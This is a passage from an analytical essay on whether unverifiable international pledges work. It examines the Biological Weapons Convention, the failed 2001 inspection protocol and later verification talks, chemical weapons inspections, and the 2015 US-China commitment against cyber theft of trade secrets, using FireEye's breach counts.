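Several things suggest that belief in a hidden American programme was not the main cause. Soviet intelligence searched for one until 1992 and never found it. Zilinskas thinks that the heads of the intelligence services must have seen raw reports showing that Nixon had kept his word. Ovchinnikov and Smirnov, who argued most strongly that there was an American threat, both stood to gain from that claim. Officials lower down could still believe it sincerely. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, visited American sites with a Soviet delegation in December 1991. He later wrote that the visit convinced him there was no American programme. He defected in 1992.

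The episode shows a drawback of unverifiable agreements that critics seldom mention: an honest state can't prove its honesty. Journalists had watched the Americans destroy their stocks, but this made little difference in Moscow. Regular inspections might have convinced more people, as the visit convinced Alibek, but they would not have persuaded anyone determined to believe that the work had moved to a university.

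### How many programmes there were

The Soviet case is so large that it can obscure what other states did. If the treaty restrained other governments, the number that sought biological weapons should reflect it, but published counts differ widely.

| Source of the count | Period | What it includes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| American officials, from 1988 | 1972 and 1988 | States said to have offensive programmes | 4, rising to 10 |
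| Carus | 1915–2015 | States that had, probably had or possibly had a programme | 23 in all, with possibly 8 active in 1990 |
| Poor Toulabi | 1946–2010 | States that decided to seek the weapon or took clear steps towards it | 10 pursued it and 6 possessed it |

Some of the difference comes from definitions. Carus's full review, published in 2017, goes back to the First World War and includes doubtful cases. Poor Toulabi starts after the Second World War and leaves out states where the only evidence is unsupported accusations. His two figures also overlap and together cover eleven states.

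The American figures changed for another reason. Officials raised their total from ten states to 13 by 2001, then cut it to six by 2006–07. They publicly named nine of the original ten: China, Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, the Soviet Union, Syria and Taiwan. Poor Toulabi finds no programme in Iran, Libya, Syria or Taiwan, and could not determine whether China had one. British and American experts who entered Libya after 2003 found that its long-suspected programme had never existed. Officials did not name Israel or South Africa, both of which Poor Toulabi counts as possessors. Leitenberg thinks the true number was probably flat from the mid-1970s and then fell.

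Poor Toulabi traced accusations back to their sources and found that many authors were repeating the same few government statements, until the claims came to look like established facts. But if small programmes often come to light only after they end, his stricter method will miss some that are still running.

His dates allow a rough before-and-after comparison. Four states (France, Israel, Egypt and North Korea) began programmes in the 26 years from 1946 to 1971, and three (Iraq, Rhodesia and South Africa) began them in the 39 years from 1972 to 2010. The yearly rate halved, even though decolonisation had created many more states that could have tried. This fits the view that the treaty discouraged newcomers, but three undiscovered programmes begun after 1971 would erase the difference.

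Membership of the convention was a poor guide to which states had biological weapons programmes. By Poor Toulabi's dates, six states had active programmes in 1988. The Soviet Union, South Africa and North Korea were full parties, Egypt and Iraq had signed but not ratified, and Israel had never joined. This gives some support to the selection argument, because half of these states avoided a full commitment, but the other half made the commitment and broke it.

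### Iraq and South Africa

Iraq first tried to develop biological weapons in the 1970s but gave up because it made too little progress. It tried again in the mid-1980s, and Iraqi officials later said they wanted a stopgap deterrent until they could build a nuclear bomb. Only about a hundred people worked on the program. Before the 1991 Gulf War they had filled some 200 bombs and 25 missile warheads, which were badly suited to spreading disease. The Arms Control Association reports that Iraq placed such weapons at four sites and gave advance authority to launch them.

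The convention's procedures played no part in uncovering Iraq's biological weapons programme. Iraq had to accept United Nations inspectors after it lost the Gulf War, and they had established most of the facts by October 1995. The defection of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law that August helped them. Their success supports the case for inspection, but few states would accept this kind of inspection unless they had first been defeated.

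South Africa violated the convention more directly, because it ratified it in 1975 and began its programme in the early 1980s. The apartheid government wanted poisons and germs for assassination and sabotage. The programme's two main laboratories had around 160 technical staff, but only a few of them knew about the military work. No treaty procedure caught South Africa either. According to Poor Toulabi, the outgoing white government wound the programme down by 1993 to keep it from the public and from its successors. Leitenberg says American and British pressure on the new government in 1994–95 was instrumental in ending it. In both accounts, the country's change of regime mattered more than the treaty.

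### Norm or lack of military use?

Most states have never sought biological weapons, but this may be because the weapons aren't much good rather than because of the norm against them. They act slowly and depend on the weather, and the attacker can't be sure whom they will infect. They work best as a surprise, which makes them a poor deterrent. Japan used them in China during the Second World War to no military effect.

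The order of events supports this view. Britain gave up its programme in 1956, France in 1967, and Canada and the United States in 1969, all before there was a treaty to sign. Poor Toulabi concludes that the convention did not directly lead any state to abandon biological weapons. By contrast, several states gave up chemical weapons when they joined the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which has inspectors. Part of the reason for the difference may be that the governments easiest to persuade had already given up biological weapons by 1972. Canada's decision also owed something to growing international support for a ban, so the norm may have influenced governments before the treaty was written.

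The Soviet Union's heavy spending on biological weapons is weak evidence that they were useful, because its own generals had doubted them and the programme's champions had careers and research budgets at stake. The weapons' purpose is also unclear. Zilinskas describes a theoretical plan to spread contagious disease among Americans who had survived a nuclear war, but Leitenberg points out that the delivery systems could not reach the United States beyond Alaska, so the likely targets were Europe and China.

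The two explanations are also hard to separate. A state that must hide its biological weapons can't openly train with them or threaten anyone with them, so the ban makes them less useful. A ban is also easier to keep when the weapons are less useful, as Lamberth and Scharre argued about gas.

Comparing biological with chemical weapons helps a little to separate the effect of the legal ban from that of moral condemnation, because many governments condemned both but no treaty banned possession of chemical weapons until the 1990s. Poor Toulabi's tables list at least seven states that began a chemical programme between 1972 and 1992: Chile, Iran, Libya, Rhodesia, South Africa, Syria and Yugoslavia. Only three states began a biological one, and five of the seven pursued chemical weapons alone. The legal ban may have steered them away from biological weapons. But chemical weapons are also easier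 to make and more useful in battle, as Iraq showed by using over 100,000 chemical munitions, so a government that ignored treaties might have made the same choice.

Genetic engineering provides another test, since it seemed likely to make germs better weapons. If states held back from biological weapons only because they were of little use, the new techniques should have revived interest among advanced countries. They did so in the Soviet Union but not in the United States, which led the world in the science. This suggests that the norm, or at least domestic laws and open institutions, restrained the United States. The evidence is not strong, because American nuclear weapons made even improved germs unnecessary.

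Better evidence would come from countries with good laboratories, dangerous neighbours and no nuclear weapons. Some of their governments probably considered a biological weapons programme after 1975 and decided against it, and historians may one day be able to read the minutes. The treaty helped restrain these governments if their officials worried about breaking it and being found out, but probably didn't if they discussed only practical problems such as wind, storage and cost.

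## Did the pledge lead to inspection? The protocol that failed in 2001

Supporters of unverifiable agreements also claim that a weak agreement can lead to a stronger one. The Biological Weapons Convention is a good test because its members tried to add inspections. From 1995 to 2001 they negotiated a protocol, or supplementary treaty, that would have required governments to declare their most relevant laboratories and let inspectors visit some of them. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the convention still has no inspectors. The argument over the protocol also raised the question of whether inspections that would miss most cheating are better than none.

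### How the talks began

Members of the convention hold a review conference about every five years. At the 1991 conference, several governments wanted to start negotiating inspections, but the United States blocked them. Kenneth Ward, who was deputy head of the American delegation for most of the talks that followed, explains in *The BWC Protocol* (2004) that American officials thought verification would be extremely difficult at best and beyond the ability of an international body. As a compromise, the conference set up a group of government scientists, known as VEREX, to study what was technically possible.

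VEREX met in 1992 and 1993 and examined 21 possible measures, ranging from searching scientific journals and satellite images to taking samples and stationing inspectors permanently at a factory. It concluded that no single measure would be enough, but some could be useful in combination. Ward dismisses these results as vague and inconclusive, and thinks the exercise mainly kept the idea of a protocol alive until American policy changed. The scientists did not settle how much cheating any combination would catch, which was what governments most needed to know.

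American policy changed under President Clinton. His officials still doubted that anyone could verify the convention, but they thought that more openness about biological work might deter violations. In September 1994 a special conference of the convention's members created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding text. The group would decide by consensus, so any member could block the result.

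The group's mandate had four parts. Western countries wanted measures to check compliance, Russia insisted on "definitions of terms and objective criteria", and developing countries and China insisted on Article X, which encourages members to share biological equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. The remaining part covered the voluntary declarations that members already exchanged. Ward argues that this bargain doomed the talks, because it gave some governments a right to demand things that would weaken the convention.

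### What the draft required

After six years the negotiators had a 343-page working draft, full of square brackets around disputed wording. On 30 March 2001 the group's chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, offered a 218-page compromise text with three main parts.

Each year, every government would declare its biodefence work, its high-containment laboratories (built to stop dangerous germs escaping), its work with listed germs and toxins, and certain plants that produced microbes. Inspectors would visit a random selection of the declared sites, although each site could decide what to show them. A member that suspected a violation could also request an investigation of a particular facility, or of a suspicious release or outbreak like the one that caused the Sverdlovsk anthrax deaths of 1979.

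If a defector reported that a vaccine factory had a hidden line for making anthrax, another government could ask for an investigation. The other members would then vote on it, and the majority required would depend on the circumstances. If they approved, inspectors would go to the factory and ask to see the line. The host could use "managed access", which meant refusing a request but offering another way to answer the inspectors' question. This protected legitimate secrets, but it also gave a guilty host a way to delay.

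### The American case against it

On 10 July 2001, Edward Lacey, a State Department official responsible for verification, gave a House subcommittee the technical objections to the protocol. International Information Programs' *U.S. Official Testifies on Biological Weapons Convention Protocol* (2001) prints his statement in full. His first point was that the convention bans activities according to their purpose, which inspectors can't see. Governments usually learn the purpose from someone inside the programme, which is a job for an intelligence service.

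Lacey's second point was that a biological weapons plant has no distinctive outward features. A militarily useful chemical arsenal requires many tons of agent, but a comparable biological one requires only pounds, and the equipment to make it can fit in a small part of an ordinary building. A declaration of every site that could make the agent would have to include breweries, yogurt makers and university laboratories. Any shorter list would omit most of them, and a cheat could make the agent at an undeclared site or hide the work behind legitimate research at a declared one.

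On 25 July Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, told the Ad Hoc Group that his government could not support the text even with changes (International Information Programs, *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"*, 2001). He estimated that the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant facilities, and said the list kept changing. He argued that governments would declare an almost random sample of such facilities, and inspectors would visit a random sample of those declared.

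A made-up example shows why this worried him. Suppose a country has 2,000 relevant sites, declares 50 of them and receives five random visits a year to the declared sites. If a secret weapons project is equally likely to be at any of the 2,000, inspectors have a 0.25% chance of even entering the right site that year. If the government puts the project at an undeclared site, the chance is zero. Mahley added that most visits would go to countries with large biotechnology industries, which were the least likely to be making weapons.

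Tougher inspections would not have satisfied Mahley. He said American officials had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not produce complete or reliable information. But they would expose more secrets. A drug company's total production capacity, for example, can reveal how large a market it expects. The United States also had the most extensive biodefence programme of any country in the talks, so it had the most to lose if inspectors learned about its weaknesses. A site that turned inspectors away to protect such secrets might look guilty. Coe and Vaynman describe this conflict between openness and security, but Mahley's claim was stronger, because he thought even complete openness would not reveal who was complying.

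Bolton (2001) made the political argument in *US Statement to the Fifth BWC Review Conference, November 19*, soon after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters. He argued that cheats would have joined the protocol, hidden their programmes and then claimed that it had cleared them, giving them a "safe harbor" and the United States "a false sense of security". He called this a "Maginot treaty" approach, after the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940.

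Yet the United States still backed the convention itself. When a reporter asked whether it meant to disregard the convention, Bolton answered that "we strongly support the Convention". Mahley likewise said that his government fully supported the ban and denied that the lack of a protocol would weaken the norm against these weapons. Like Roberts, they applied the argument about *false assurance* to weak inspection, not to a pledge without inspection, so the American position of 2001 gives little support to critics who reject unverifiable pledges in general.

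This position is more consistent than it may look. A state that cheats can also use its signature on an uninspected treaty as cover, but everyone knows a signature is only a promise. A clean inspection report looks like evidence of compliance, and a minister could easily give it too much weight.

### Deterrence without proof

James Leonard, a former American ambassador who had worked on the original convention, testified beside Lacey. In the hearing record, the House Committee on Government Reform's *Biological Weapons Convention Protocols* (2002), he agreed that the protocol could not give anyone high confidence of catching a cheat. He thought the United States had been right to always refuse to call it a verification protocol, but he disagreed that this made it useless.

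Leonard pointed out that the treaties on chemical and nuclear weapons also depend on intent and deal with *dual-use* technology, yet were reasonably well verified. He admitted that biology was much harder to verify. His main argument was that, under the protocol, a government thinking of cheating could never be sure that it had cleaned a site properly or that none of its scientists would defect. He recalled that UN inspectors in Iraq had found far more material for growing microbes than the country needed, and that Iraqi officials claimed someone had added a zero to the order by mistake. He also thought that hostile governments tended to overestimate what American intelligence could detect.

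He expected that a government with a secret programme would probably refuse to join the protocol. The refusal would not have ended the programme, but it would have given other countries some information, whereas joining the convention gives them very little.

Lacey and Leonard were largely answering different questions. Lacey asked whether the protocol would let the United States certify that another country was complying or cheating, which it clearly would not. Leonard asked whether it would make cheating riskier. In the basic version of the worked model, the *detection threshold* was an 11% yearly chance of exposure. If intelligence and defectors already provided 8%, the protocol would have needed to add only about three percentage points to reach that threshold.

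Routine random visits would probably not have added much. Investigations might have, because a defector's story could have led to an inspection instead of a long argument about whether the defector was lying. Lacey accepted that investigations could help deter cheating, although he thought a violator would usually have time to clean up before inspectors arrived. Two weeks later, Mahley went further and said the draft would do little to deter anyone.

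If visits rarely uncovered secret programmes, a visit that found nothing should have given governments little reassurance. Suppose analysts think there is a 30% chance that a country has a secret programme, and that a visit would uncover one 5% of the time. After a visit that finds nothing, they should lower their estimate only to about 29%. The false assurance Bolton warned about therefore depends on leaders misunderstanding what such a visit means.

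Weak inspection can mislead leaders, as it did over Iraq's nuclear programme. In the 1980s international inspectors regularly found the country's declared nuclear material in order while it worked secretly on a bomb, and foreign governments underestimated its progress. This is better evidence for Bolton's argument than anything in his speech. But after the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, governments gave nuclear inspectors wider powers, including more access to undeclared sites. They did so partly because an inspectorate already existed and its failure was embarrassing.

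The American case also relied heavily on national intelligence. Lacey cited the discovery of the Soviet and Iraqi programmes as successes, though both took years and much of the proof came from defectors or UN inspectors. Bolton accused Iraq, North Korea, Iran, Libya and Syria of having biological weapons programmes, and turned out to be wrong about Iraq and Libya. When asked whether he would use the convention's procedures to clarify his accusations, he said he didn't feel the need to, because American information was good enough. The debate in 2001 concentrated on the risk of missing real weapons, but a country without good inspections can also believe in weapons that don't exist, as the United States was about to do.

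### Would the talks have failed anyway?

Many people blamed the United States for the collapse. Ward argues that the talks would have failed even if it had stayed, because several other governments would have rejected any text that Western countries could accept.

Russia wanted to define more than a dozen terms in the convention and to set quantities of germs below which a laboratory would count as innocent. A few kilograms of agent could be enough for a devastating attack, so Ward suspected that Moscow wanted legal protection for work it was still doing. A Canadian delegate asked sarcastically whether the Soviet Union had broken the convention because it did not know what the words meant. Russia also proposed excluding evidence from defectors, which had exposed its own programme, and opposed investigations of suspicious outbreaks. When the Americans mentioned Sverdlovsk, the Russian delegation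 again blamed tainted meat, although President Yeltsin had already admitted the military work there.

Other disputes were about trade. Iran, India, Pakistan and China led a campaign for new rules on exports. Under their proposal, a supplier would have had to approve a sale if the buyer promised to use the goods peacefully. If the supplier still refused, a panel of experts could have overruled it by majority vote. A government might have had to show the panel secret intelligence to defend its refusal. The proposal would also have abolished the Australia Group. Developing countries also wanted inspectors to give up random visits in years when too many laboratories asked for technical help.

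Tóth's text left out most of these demands, and the governments that had made them were unhappy. Pakistan wanted the right to refuse an investigation on grounds of national security. On 4 May, almost twelve weeks before Mahley's speech, a group that included China, Pakistan and Iran called for a return to the old draft with its brackets.

Ward's evidence of deep disagreement is convincing, but his prediction is less certain. He left the delegation in February 2001, before Tóth presented the text, and he was defending a government he had represented. He acknowledges that the talks on chemical weapons and on nuclear testing had also depended on a chairman's compromise. In those talks, he concedes, China and some developing countries attacked the text, won concessions and then allowed the talks to finish. He thinks the opposition was stronger this time. It may have been, but after the United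 States withdrew, no country had to show whether it would carry out a threat to block the protocol. The European Union still wanted the negotiations to continue.

The Ad Hoc Group's history also shows a weakness in using a pledge as a first step. Any country willing to sign the convention could join the group, which worked by consensus. Countries that the United States suspected of cheating could therefore help write the rules for catching cheats and veto any they disliked. Governments could avoid this by writing a separate treaty for countries that accept inspection, but the suspects might stay out, as Syria stayed out of the ban on chemical weapons until 2013.

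### What inspectors achieved with chemical weapons

Many negotiators had the Chemical Weapons Convention in mind as the model. It took effect in 1997, and its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Mahley thought the comparison misleading because a treaty can require governments to declare every plant that makes the main ingredients of chemical weapons, but nobody could make a similar list for biology. Although these ingredients also have civilian uses, firms make them at a limited number of plants for economic reasons, and the plants need recognisable equipment because the substances are toxic and corrosive. If someone finds an undeclared plant, its absence from the list is itself suspicious.

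Inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 70,000 tonnes of declared chemical warfare agents, and the United States finished destroying the last declared stockpile in 2023. No comparable record exists for biological weapons, and nobody outside Russia can say exactly what became of all the Soviet ones.

Syria is the best-known failure. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries removed and destroyed under OPCW supervision. Inspectors soon found gaps in the declaration and spent years asking about them, while the Syrian government went on using sarin and chlorine. Within seven months of the sarin attack of April 2017, a joint UN-OPCW team blamed the government for it. Russia then vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate. In 2021 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's voting rights, a mild penalty for using chemical weapons.

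Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and its successors began cooperating with inspectors. The British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* welcomes the destruction of 42 munitions in August 2026 and adds that investigators must still examine past attacks and identify the perpetrators. So twelve years of inspection had not found everything. Inspectors certified in 2017 that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile, but the statement accuses Russia of poisoning people with the nerve agent Novichok in 2018 and 2020.

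These cases support the American doubts about inspecting biology. Inspectors were good at removing large declared stocks but much less good at finding small hidden ones, which are the main danger in biology. But inspectors also made the facts harder to deny, whereas outsiders argued about Sverdlovsk for more than a decade before Yeltsin's admission. Comparing Sverdlovsk with Syria is not quite fair, because the Syrian attacks happened in the open. Syria got off lightly mostly because the response to exposure was weak, as it had been to the Soviet biological programme.

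### Declarations and complaints since 2001

Bolton declared the protocol dead and proposed that members instead make biological weapons work a crime at home, guard dangerous germs more carefully and accept international inspectors after a suspicious outbreak if the UN Secretary-General asked for them. The last measure amounted to compulsory inspection, although it would have begun only after people fell ill. The review conference broke up in December 2001 when the United States tried to end the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. A year later members settled for annual meetings on subjects such as national laws and laboratory security.

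Member states also kept the voluntary declarations agreed in 1986 and expanded in 1991. These *confidence-building measures* can reduce suspicion without proving compliance. Each year governments are supposed to report on matters such as their high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes and unusual outbreaks. For most of the system's history fewer than half of the members submitted a return, and the share reached about half only in the early 2020s. Nobody checks the returns, and the Soviet Union took part in the 1980s while running its secret programme, so a return is weak evidence of compliance. Low participation also counts against the hope that states will become more open on their own once they have made a pledge.

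The first formal consultative meeting under Article V took place in 1997, after Cuba accused the United States of releasing a crop-eating insect from an aircraft. Mahley told the House subcommittee that the other members had believed the American rebuttal, but the official report said only that the meeting could not reach a definite conclusion.

Russia used both Article V and Article VI in 2022, after it invaded Ukraine. It alleged that the United States was supporting military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States and Ukraine replied that the laboratories did public health work, and that American money had helped to secure dangerous germs left over from Soviet times. A consultative meeting in August and September ended without agreement. In October Russia became the first country to complain to the Security Council under Article VI, and asked the Council to set up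 a commission to investigate. On 2 November only Russia and China voted in favour. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

Most governments did not find Russia's evidence persuasive, so a pledge without inspectors can survive a false accusation. But the convention had no standing body of experts that Ukraine could ask to visit the laboratories and publish what they found. Tóth's protocol might have let Ukraine invite such a visit, but Russia might also have used it to demand repeated investigations of a country it was attacking. Leonard thought the voting rules would stop frivolous requests, and the votes of 2022 suggest he was right in this case.

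### Another attempt

In December 2022 the convention's ninth review conference created a working group to strengthen the treaty, with verification on its agenda. EIN Presswire's *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*, a copy of a US government statement, welcomes the decision and congratulates the US special representative, Ken Ward. In 2004 Ward had described reviving the Ad Hoc Group as a triumph of hope over experience. The new group's mandate allows it to consider "possible legally-binding measures", according to a transcript published by the United Nations (2026).

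American support for verification then seemed to come, unexpectedly, from Donald Trump. He told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust", as Responsible Statecraft reported. The Kremlin's spokesman called the idea "brilliant". The Trench's *A very thin gruel indeed* cautions that no official text of the prepared speech seems to be available, and that the relevant government agencies may not have approved some of Trump's policy remarks.

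Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged diplomats to use the political opening even if they doubted the technology, but noted in December that nothing further had happened. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* makes the basic objection that software can't create a verification system that the members have not agreed to. Software could help them compare the information they already collect. For instance, it might flag that a country has imported more fermenters than its declared vaccine industry needs. Lacey's problem would remain, because a purchase record doesn't show what the buyer intends to do.

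The working group was supposed to finish by the end of 2025, but that December it failed to adopt its final report and decided to continue (Guthrie 2025). Richard Guthrie has followed the convention's meetings for two decades and publishes daily reports on them. *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events 2026), his account of the February 2026 session, describes clear agreement that the next review conference, in 2027, should create another group to discuss compliance and verification. The United States wanted that group to concentrate on Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require states to destroy them. Others wanted it to cover more of the convention, and some wanted to include the promise to share technology.

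The session of 17–21 August made more progress. By the end, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That figure includes passages agreed only in informal talks, and all of it is provisional until members adopt the complete report. The remaining passages are among the hardest. Delegates agreed on nearly all the points that future verification talks might cover, but only after American delegates had asked about the words "legally-binding". Guthrie's reports on the week mention no American plan for AI verification.

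Some of the disputes also arose in the 1990s talks. Importing countries still want to challenge refusals to sell them equipment, and exporting countries still want to decide for themselves what to sell. Iran and Russia had raised objections at recent sessions. This lends some support to Ward's view that the protocol's problems went well beyond American opposition, although the United States has continued to object too.

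Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie heard individual delegates wonder whether they should work through another forum instead. Guthrie suggests the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which has no clause on sharing technology that could cause disputes.

UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention* lists the final session for 7–11 December 2026. Success there would let the 2027 review conference set up a new group to discuss verification, 36 years after the conference that created VEREX, but it would not bring inspectors.

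## What did political cyber commitments change?

Promises about hacking are easier to test than the biological weapons ban, although no inspectors check compliance with either. Secret weapons laboratories are rare and can stay hidden for decades, whereas states break into one another's computers all the time and security companies are paid to find the intruders. Governments made two promises in 2015 that are specific enough to test. In July, a group of United Nations experts agreed on eleven norms, including one against damaging infrastructure that the public depends on. In September, the United States and China promised each other not to steal trade secrets for the benefit of their companies. The September promise was backed by a threat of sanctions, while the UN norms had no agreed penalty.

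### What Obama and Xi promised

Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced their commitment on 25 September 2015, during Xi's state visit to Washington. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015), neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The two governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with malicious hacking. They would set up a hotline for problems with these requests, and senior officials would meet twice a year to review how well the two sides were responding.

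Like the ban in the Biological Weapons Convention, the promise depends on purpose. It allows ordinary espionage, such as Chinese hackers breaking into an American aircraft maker to learn how a fighter performs, but treats passing the same drawings to a Chinese company that builds airliners as theft. An investigator may be able to see which files left the network, but usually can't see who read them afterwards. The word "knowingly" also lets a government deny responsibility by blaming private hackers. Xi had told Obama that he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people, and Obama said he understood, according to the White House transcript, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015).

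The exemption for ordinary espionage was large. That summer the American government had disclosed that hackers, whom officials believed to be Chinese, had stolen the records of about 22 million people from the federal personnel agency. The new promise would not have forbidden that theft. The American government wanted the exemption too, to protect its own spying.

The promise came after months of pressure. In April 2015 Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on foreign hackers and on those who profited from their thefts, and in August newspapers reported that officials were preparing to use it against Chinese companies. On 16 September, nine days before the deal was announced, he called the theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop" (Congressional Research Service, *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*). He then held the sanctions back, but on the day he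 announced the deal he threatened to use them against persistent hackers (Spetalnick and Martina, 2015, *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary*). China's behaviour afterwards therefore can't show what the promise would have done without the threat.

### What FireEye counted

The best-known attempt to measure the effect is *Redline Drawn* (2016), which the American security company FireEye published nine months after the summit. FireEye reviewed activity since early 2013 by 72 groups that it believed were based in China or worked for Chinese state interests. It found 262 compromises, meaning cases in which a group had entered a victim's network from outside. Of these, 182 were on American networks and the rest were in 25 other countries or territories. The data came from FireEye's own investigations, the networks it monitored for customers and the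 detection products it sold.

FireEye published a monthly chart without printing each month's figure, but journalists reported some of the figures. The table takes them from FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016), a press round-up by China Digital Times (2016), and Softpedia's *Chinese cyber-espionage operations at an all-time low*.

| Period | Active compromises in a month | Reported by |
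|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | More than 60 | China Digital Times |
| April 2014 | More than 70 | FCW |
| After the September 2015 promise | About 10, then falling | Softpedia |
| April 2016 | A handful | China Digital Times |
| May 2016 | Fewer than 5 | FCW |

Breaches began to decline in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. They dropped further shortly before Xi's visit, which FireEye thought Beijing might have arranged to avoid embarrassment. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that breaches had fallen by 90% in two years and that China appeared to be keeping its word. Both could be true even if the promise did not cause the fall, as with the monetary treaty that von Stein studied.

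In its monthly figures, FireEye seems to have counted each compromise in every month that it stayed active. If it had counted each one only once, February 2013 and April 2014 alone would account for half of the 262. A lower monthly figure could therefore mean that hackers were breaking in less often or that defenders were removing them sooner.

FireEye's figures for the last few months are the least reliable. The national security blog emptywheel pointed out that they might rise as companies called FireEye in to deal with hacks that had started months or years earlier. FireEye's investigators reported that the median intrusion in 2015 went undiscovered for 146 days, and the study covered only about eight months after the promise. The fall between 2014 and early 2015 is more reliable, because investigators had much longer to find those intrusions. FireEye's finding is also more credible because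 the company sold protection against hackers and had no obvious reason to announce that they were going away.

### Why the hacking fell

FireEye attributed the decline to Xi's reforms, publicity about Chinese hacking and American pressure. Since taking power in late 2012, Xi had been bringing the many military and government hacking units under central control, and his campaign against corruption targeted officials who used state resources for private purposes. Soldiers who hacked foreign companies on the side and sold what they stole now ran a greater risk. Jack Goldsmith, the sceptic about cyber treaties, gave most of the credit to these reforms and some to American exposure of the hackers.

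One of FireEye's managers also told FCW that reorganising the army might have caused an "administrative lull". The main reorganisation of the military's cyber units came on 31 December 2015, about eighteen months after the decline began, so it could explain the very low figures of 2016 but not the initial decline. The anti-corruption campaign, which began in early 2013, is a more likely cause of that.

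Publicity by itself seems to have achieved little. In February 2013 FireEye's investigators published a detailed report linking years of corporate theft to one Chinese army unit, but fourteen months later the monthly count was higher than before. The decline began around May 2014, when the United States indicted the five army officers. This suggests that the indictments had more effect than the publicity, although it is only one coincidence of timing, and other things were changing in China that year.

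Better concealment could also explain part of the decline. American intelligence officials told the New York Times (reproduced by China Digital Times) that much of the hacking had moved from the army to China's intelligence agencies. Those agencies could say they were after national security secrets, which were often hard to distinguish from commercial ones when the target was a satellite or ship design. The remaining hackers chose their targets more carefully and covered their tracks. If so, FireEye's count fell by more than the hacking did. Some groups had also moved to other countries, which would have protected American companies without reducing theft worldwide.

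FireEye saw no coordinated change in how the 72 groups behaved, though an order from Beijing to respect the promise should have left some trace. One group kept using the same tools to break into chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States from mid-2014 to June 2016. Another stopped attacking American organisations and turned to targets in Taiwan, India and Japan. But FireEye doubted that the Chinese government closely directed all the groups, so the lack of a common pattern doesn't show that there was no order.

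The study also contains evidence more favourable to the promise. FireEye listed ten cases, or clusters of cases, in which Chinese groups were active in corporate networks between August 2015 and May 2016. It did not report seeing trade secrets leave the network in any of them, although in several the intruders seemed to be preparing files for removal. One group had packed up data on navigation projects at an American software company in 2014. It returned in early 2016 and looked at files on the same project, but transferred nothing out. The hackers may have had new instructions, been interrupted or simply been harder to observe.

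Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, thought several causes had worked together, including the threat of sanctions. A senior American official told Reuters that the government was not ready to say China was fully complying, but that the second round of talks had gone well. The talks gave the two governments a place to raise individual cases, and would probably have been harder to arrange without the commitment.

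### The accusations of 2017 and 2018

In November 2017, American prosecutors charged three men from a security company in Guangzhou, China. They alleged that in January 2016, less than four months after the promise, one of the men stole technical and commercial documents about a satellite positioning product from Trimble, a Californian company. This looks like the sort of theft that the promise forbade. Private researchers had linked the security company to China's Ministry of State Security, but the prosecutors did not accuse the Chinese government. China would not have broken its promise if the hackers were working for themselves.

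The Trump administration accused the Chinese government directly in March 2018, at the end of an investigation into Chinese trade practices. In a presidential memorandum (Federal Register, 2018), it concluded that China "conducts and supports" intrusions into American companies' networks. The Office of the US Trade Representative estimated that China's policies cost the American economy at least $50 billion a year and announced duties of 25%. That estimate combined hacking with Chinese purchases of American companies and pressure on foreign firms to hand over technology, so it doesn't show how much the hacking alone cost. According to the memorandum, the intrusions served both China's economic development and its military modernisation, but the 2015 promise covered only theft for commercial advantage.

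Some of the 2018 indictments are better evidence than others about China's promise. In October prosecutors charged two Chinese intelligence officers and eight other people over a scheme to steal the design of an airliner engine. The alleged hacking ran from January 2010 to May 2015, so it ended before China made the promise.

The December case is stronger. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, two members of a hacking group known as APT10 worked with the Ministry of State Security's bureau in Tianjin, and the group's intrusions continued until about 2018. The hackers broke into companies that run computer systems for other businesses and used that access to reach those businesses. Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general, said this activity "violates the commitment" of 2015, as Next TV's *Justice Charges Chinese Hackers* reported. Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Japan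 supported the accusation. The Australian statement cited the G20's version of the promise and another that China had made to Australia in 2017. The promise let these governments accuse China of breaking its own word rather than an American rule, which is what supporters say a shared standard should do.

It is harder to show that China was punished for breaking Xi's promise on hacking. Courthouse News' *US Charges 2 as Chinese Cyberattacks Draw Global Censure* (2018) noted that the two accused men were still at large when the charges were announced, and China does not extradite its citizens. The tariffs were a real cost, but Donald Trump had campaigned against Chinese trade practices for years and would probably have imposed duties even if Xi had never made the promise. The tariffs also did not restore compliance. In its 2024 review of them, USTR said that China had become "even more aggressive,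 particularly through cyber intrusions and cybertheft". USTR was defending the tariffs and was not neutral, but it could have defended them more easily by reporting that they had stopped the hacking.

### How much credit the promise deserves

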